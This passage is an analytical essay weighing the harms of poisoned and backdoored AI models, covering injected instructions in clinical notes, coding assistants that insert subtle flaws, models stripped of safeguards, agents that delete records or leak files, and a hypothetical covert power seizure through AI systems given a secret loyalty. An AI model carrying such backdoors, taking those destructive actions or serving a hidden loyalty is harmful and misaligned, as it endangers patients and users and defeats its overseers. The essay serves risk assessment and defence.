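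*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing threat than poisoned training data. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test with more than a million prompts, in which nine leading models could repeat false medical claims from the realistic hospital notes and social media discussions they were given. Wrong advice harms a patient just as much whether it comes from a false note or from poisoned training data, but a hospital can correct the note much more easily than the model's weights.

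### Unsafe code, failed safeguards and harmful actions

Other experiments have produced models that write insecure code, comply with requests they should refuse, or take harmful actions as agents. Nobody has shown that poisoned training data has caused any of these harms to the public, but the likely consequences are fairly clear.

Insecure code from a poisoned coding assistant can harm people who have never used AI. If a pharmacy's programmers used such an assistant to build its website, a thief might be able to read customers' prescriptions. Withdrawing or fixing the assistant would not repair the website, so the harm could continue for years afterwards. Clean models also write insecure code, so poisoning is hard to recognise from the code alone. But ordinary security tests can find many flaws, and the pharmacy can fix them without knowing the cause.

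When poison removes a model's safeguards, the victims are again mostly people other than the user, because a user who gets past the safeguards wants the harmful answer. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools to help with cyberattacks, so there is demand for such a model. If a freely downloadable model gives the same help, the poisoned one adds little danger. The danger is greater with the most capable models, because their safeguards may be all that stops users from getting help they couldn't find elsewhere.

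A poisoned agent can do harm without a person acting on its answer. It might delete a company's records, send private files to a stranger or, like the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment, run an attacker's program on the user's machine. A company can restore deleted records from a backup, but some actions can't be reversed, such as revealing a patient's diagnosis to a stranger.

### What sets the scale of harm

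The harm from a fault depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it may do without approval. Suppose a poisoned model gives the wrong dose for one medicine. In a quiz app, somebody loses a point. In a hospital where the model only answers questions, a nurse may recognise that the dose is wrong. If the model can also change prescriptions without approval, the wrong dose may reach a patient before anybody checks it.

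One model also serves many people. A doctor who is wrong about a medicine can harm only their own patients, and a second doctor may well disagree. A model that makes the same mistake repeats it to everyone who asks, and a patient who seeks a second opinion from another app may get the same model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, spread over several companies' models.

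A fault can therefore be very rare and still affect many people. Let $N$ be the number of conversations a day, $f$ the share in which the fault appears, and $c$ the share of those faults that somebody catches in time. The number of conversations a day in which the fault gets through is

$$N\times f\times(1-c)$$

With 100 million conversations a day and a fault in one per million, the fault appears in

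$$100{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=100$$

conversations a day. If people catch 90% of the faults, ten a day still get through, or 900 in 90 days. A developer who tested the model on 100,000 random prompts before release would probably have missed the fault.

The harm from these 100 conversations would depend on their subjects, which could be anything from recipes to heart medicines. An attacker could also concentrate the fault on one group. If it appeared only in answers about a rare illness, it might affect nearly everybody with that illness who used the system, while the overall rate remained one in a million. These people would probably live far apart and have no reason to compare their answers, though a patients' organisation might notice the pattern before the developer did.

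AI systems are also moving into more critical settings. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Such figures show how widespread AI use is, but they are only weak evidence of how much damage a fault could do, because that depends on what the AI is used for. A government office that uses a model to draft letters is much less exposed than one that uses it to decide who receives a benefit.

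### Attacks on infrastructure

Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack set in 2028, when AI writes roughly 95% of new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers poison a leading coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. Banks, government agencies and military contractors use the code, and the officers exploit the flaws to get into financial, military and industrial systems. The agent's developer discovers the poisoning nine months later. By then nobody can tell safe code from unsafe code, and companies have to rewrite much of the code.

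The attack works only if five conditions hold. A handful of models must write most important software, and the attacker must be able to poison one of them. The flaws must be common enough to be useful but too rare to attract attention. Reviewers and security tests must miss them, and the attacker must find them before anyone else does. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a state with enough money and skill could make several of them more likely at once.

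The first condition is becoming easier to believe. Banerjee and Aarne note that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, said AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. The second condition is much less certain, since even the single fixed command in Hu and colleagues' agents worked far better in some training runs than in others. The attackers in the scenario avoid some of this difficulty by breaking into the company first, so the scenario isn't evidence of what someone could do just by posting text online.

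A state that can already break into systems through ordinary software flaws might still have a reason to poison a model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that each conventional attack takes separate effort, whereas one poisoned model could weaken thousands of systems. That is a real advantage, but discovery would expose the whole operation, and the flaws could end up in software that the attacker's own country uses.

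Bengio and colleagues report that attackers have used AI tools in real cyberattacks, but this is only limited support for the scenario. Those attackers chose to use the tools, so their attacks don't show that anyone could secretly poison a coding agent that other people rely on. Similar tools could also help defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

### A covert seizure of power

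People who try to seize power illegally usually need many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did much of those people's work, and a small group had given the systems a secret loyalty to itself, fewer people would be able to refuse. Banerjee and Aarne describe possible parts of such a takeover, such as biased briefings for policymakers and autonomous weapons that avoid certain targets, though they don't describe a full one.

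The argument assumes that governments will give AI systems real authority over weapons, policing or administration. It also assumes that the planted loyalty would work in situations its creators hadn't foreseen, survive every test and update, and stay hidden until it was too late to resist. No published experiment has produced a loyalty like this. A government that bought systems from several developers would be harder to capture through any one developer, and officers who had to confirm important orders could still refuse them.

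These protections depend on choices that governments have yet to make. An army that wanted faster decisions might stop asking officers to confirm orders, and an office that wanted to save money might use one supplier for everything. The objection that people would remain in charge therefore depends on rules that keep them there. Such a plot also seems unlikely to begin with poisoned web pages, because someone senior inside a developer or a government would have much better access. The argument is mainly a reason to watch insiders.

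Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% probability of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. Their argument covers any loss of control, whether or not anyone poisoned the system. The principle is reasonable, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. But the 5% is a threshold for action rather than an estimate, and nobody has a sound way to calculate how likely poisoning is to lead to such an outcome.
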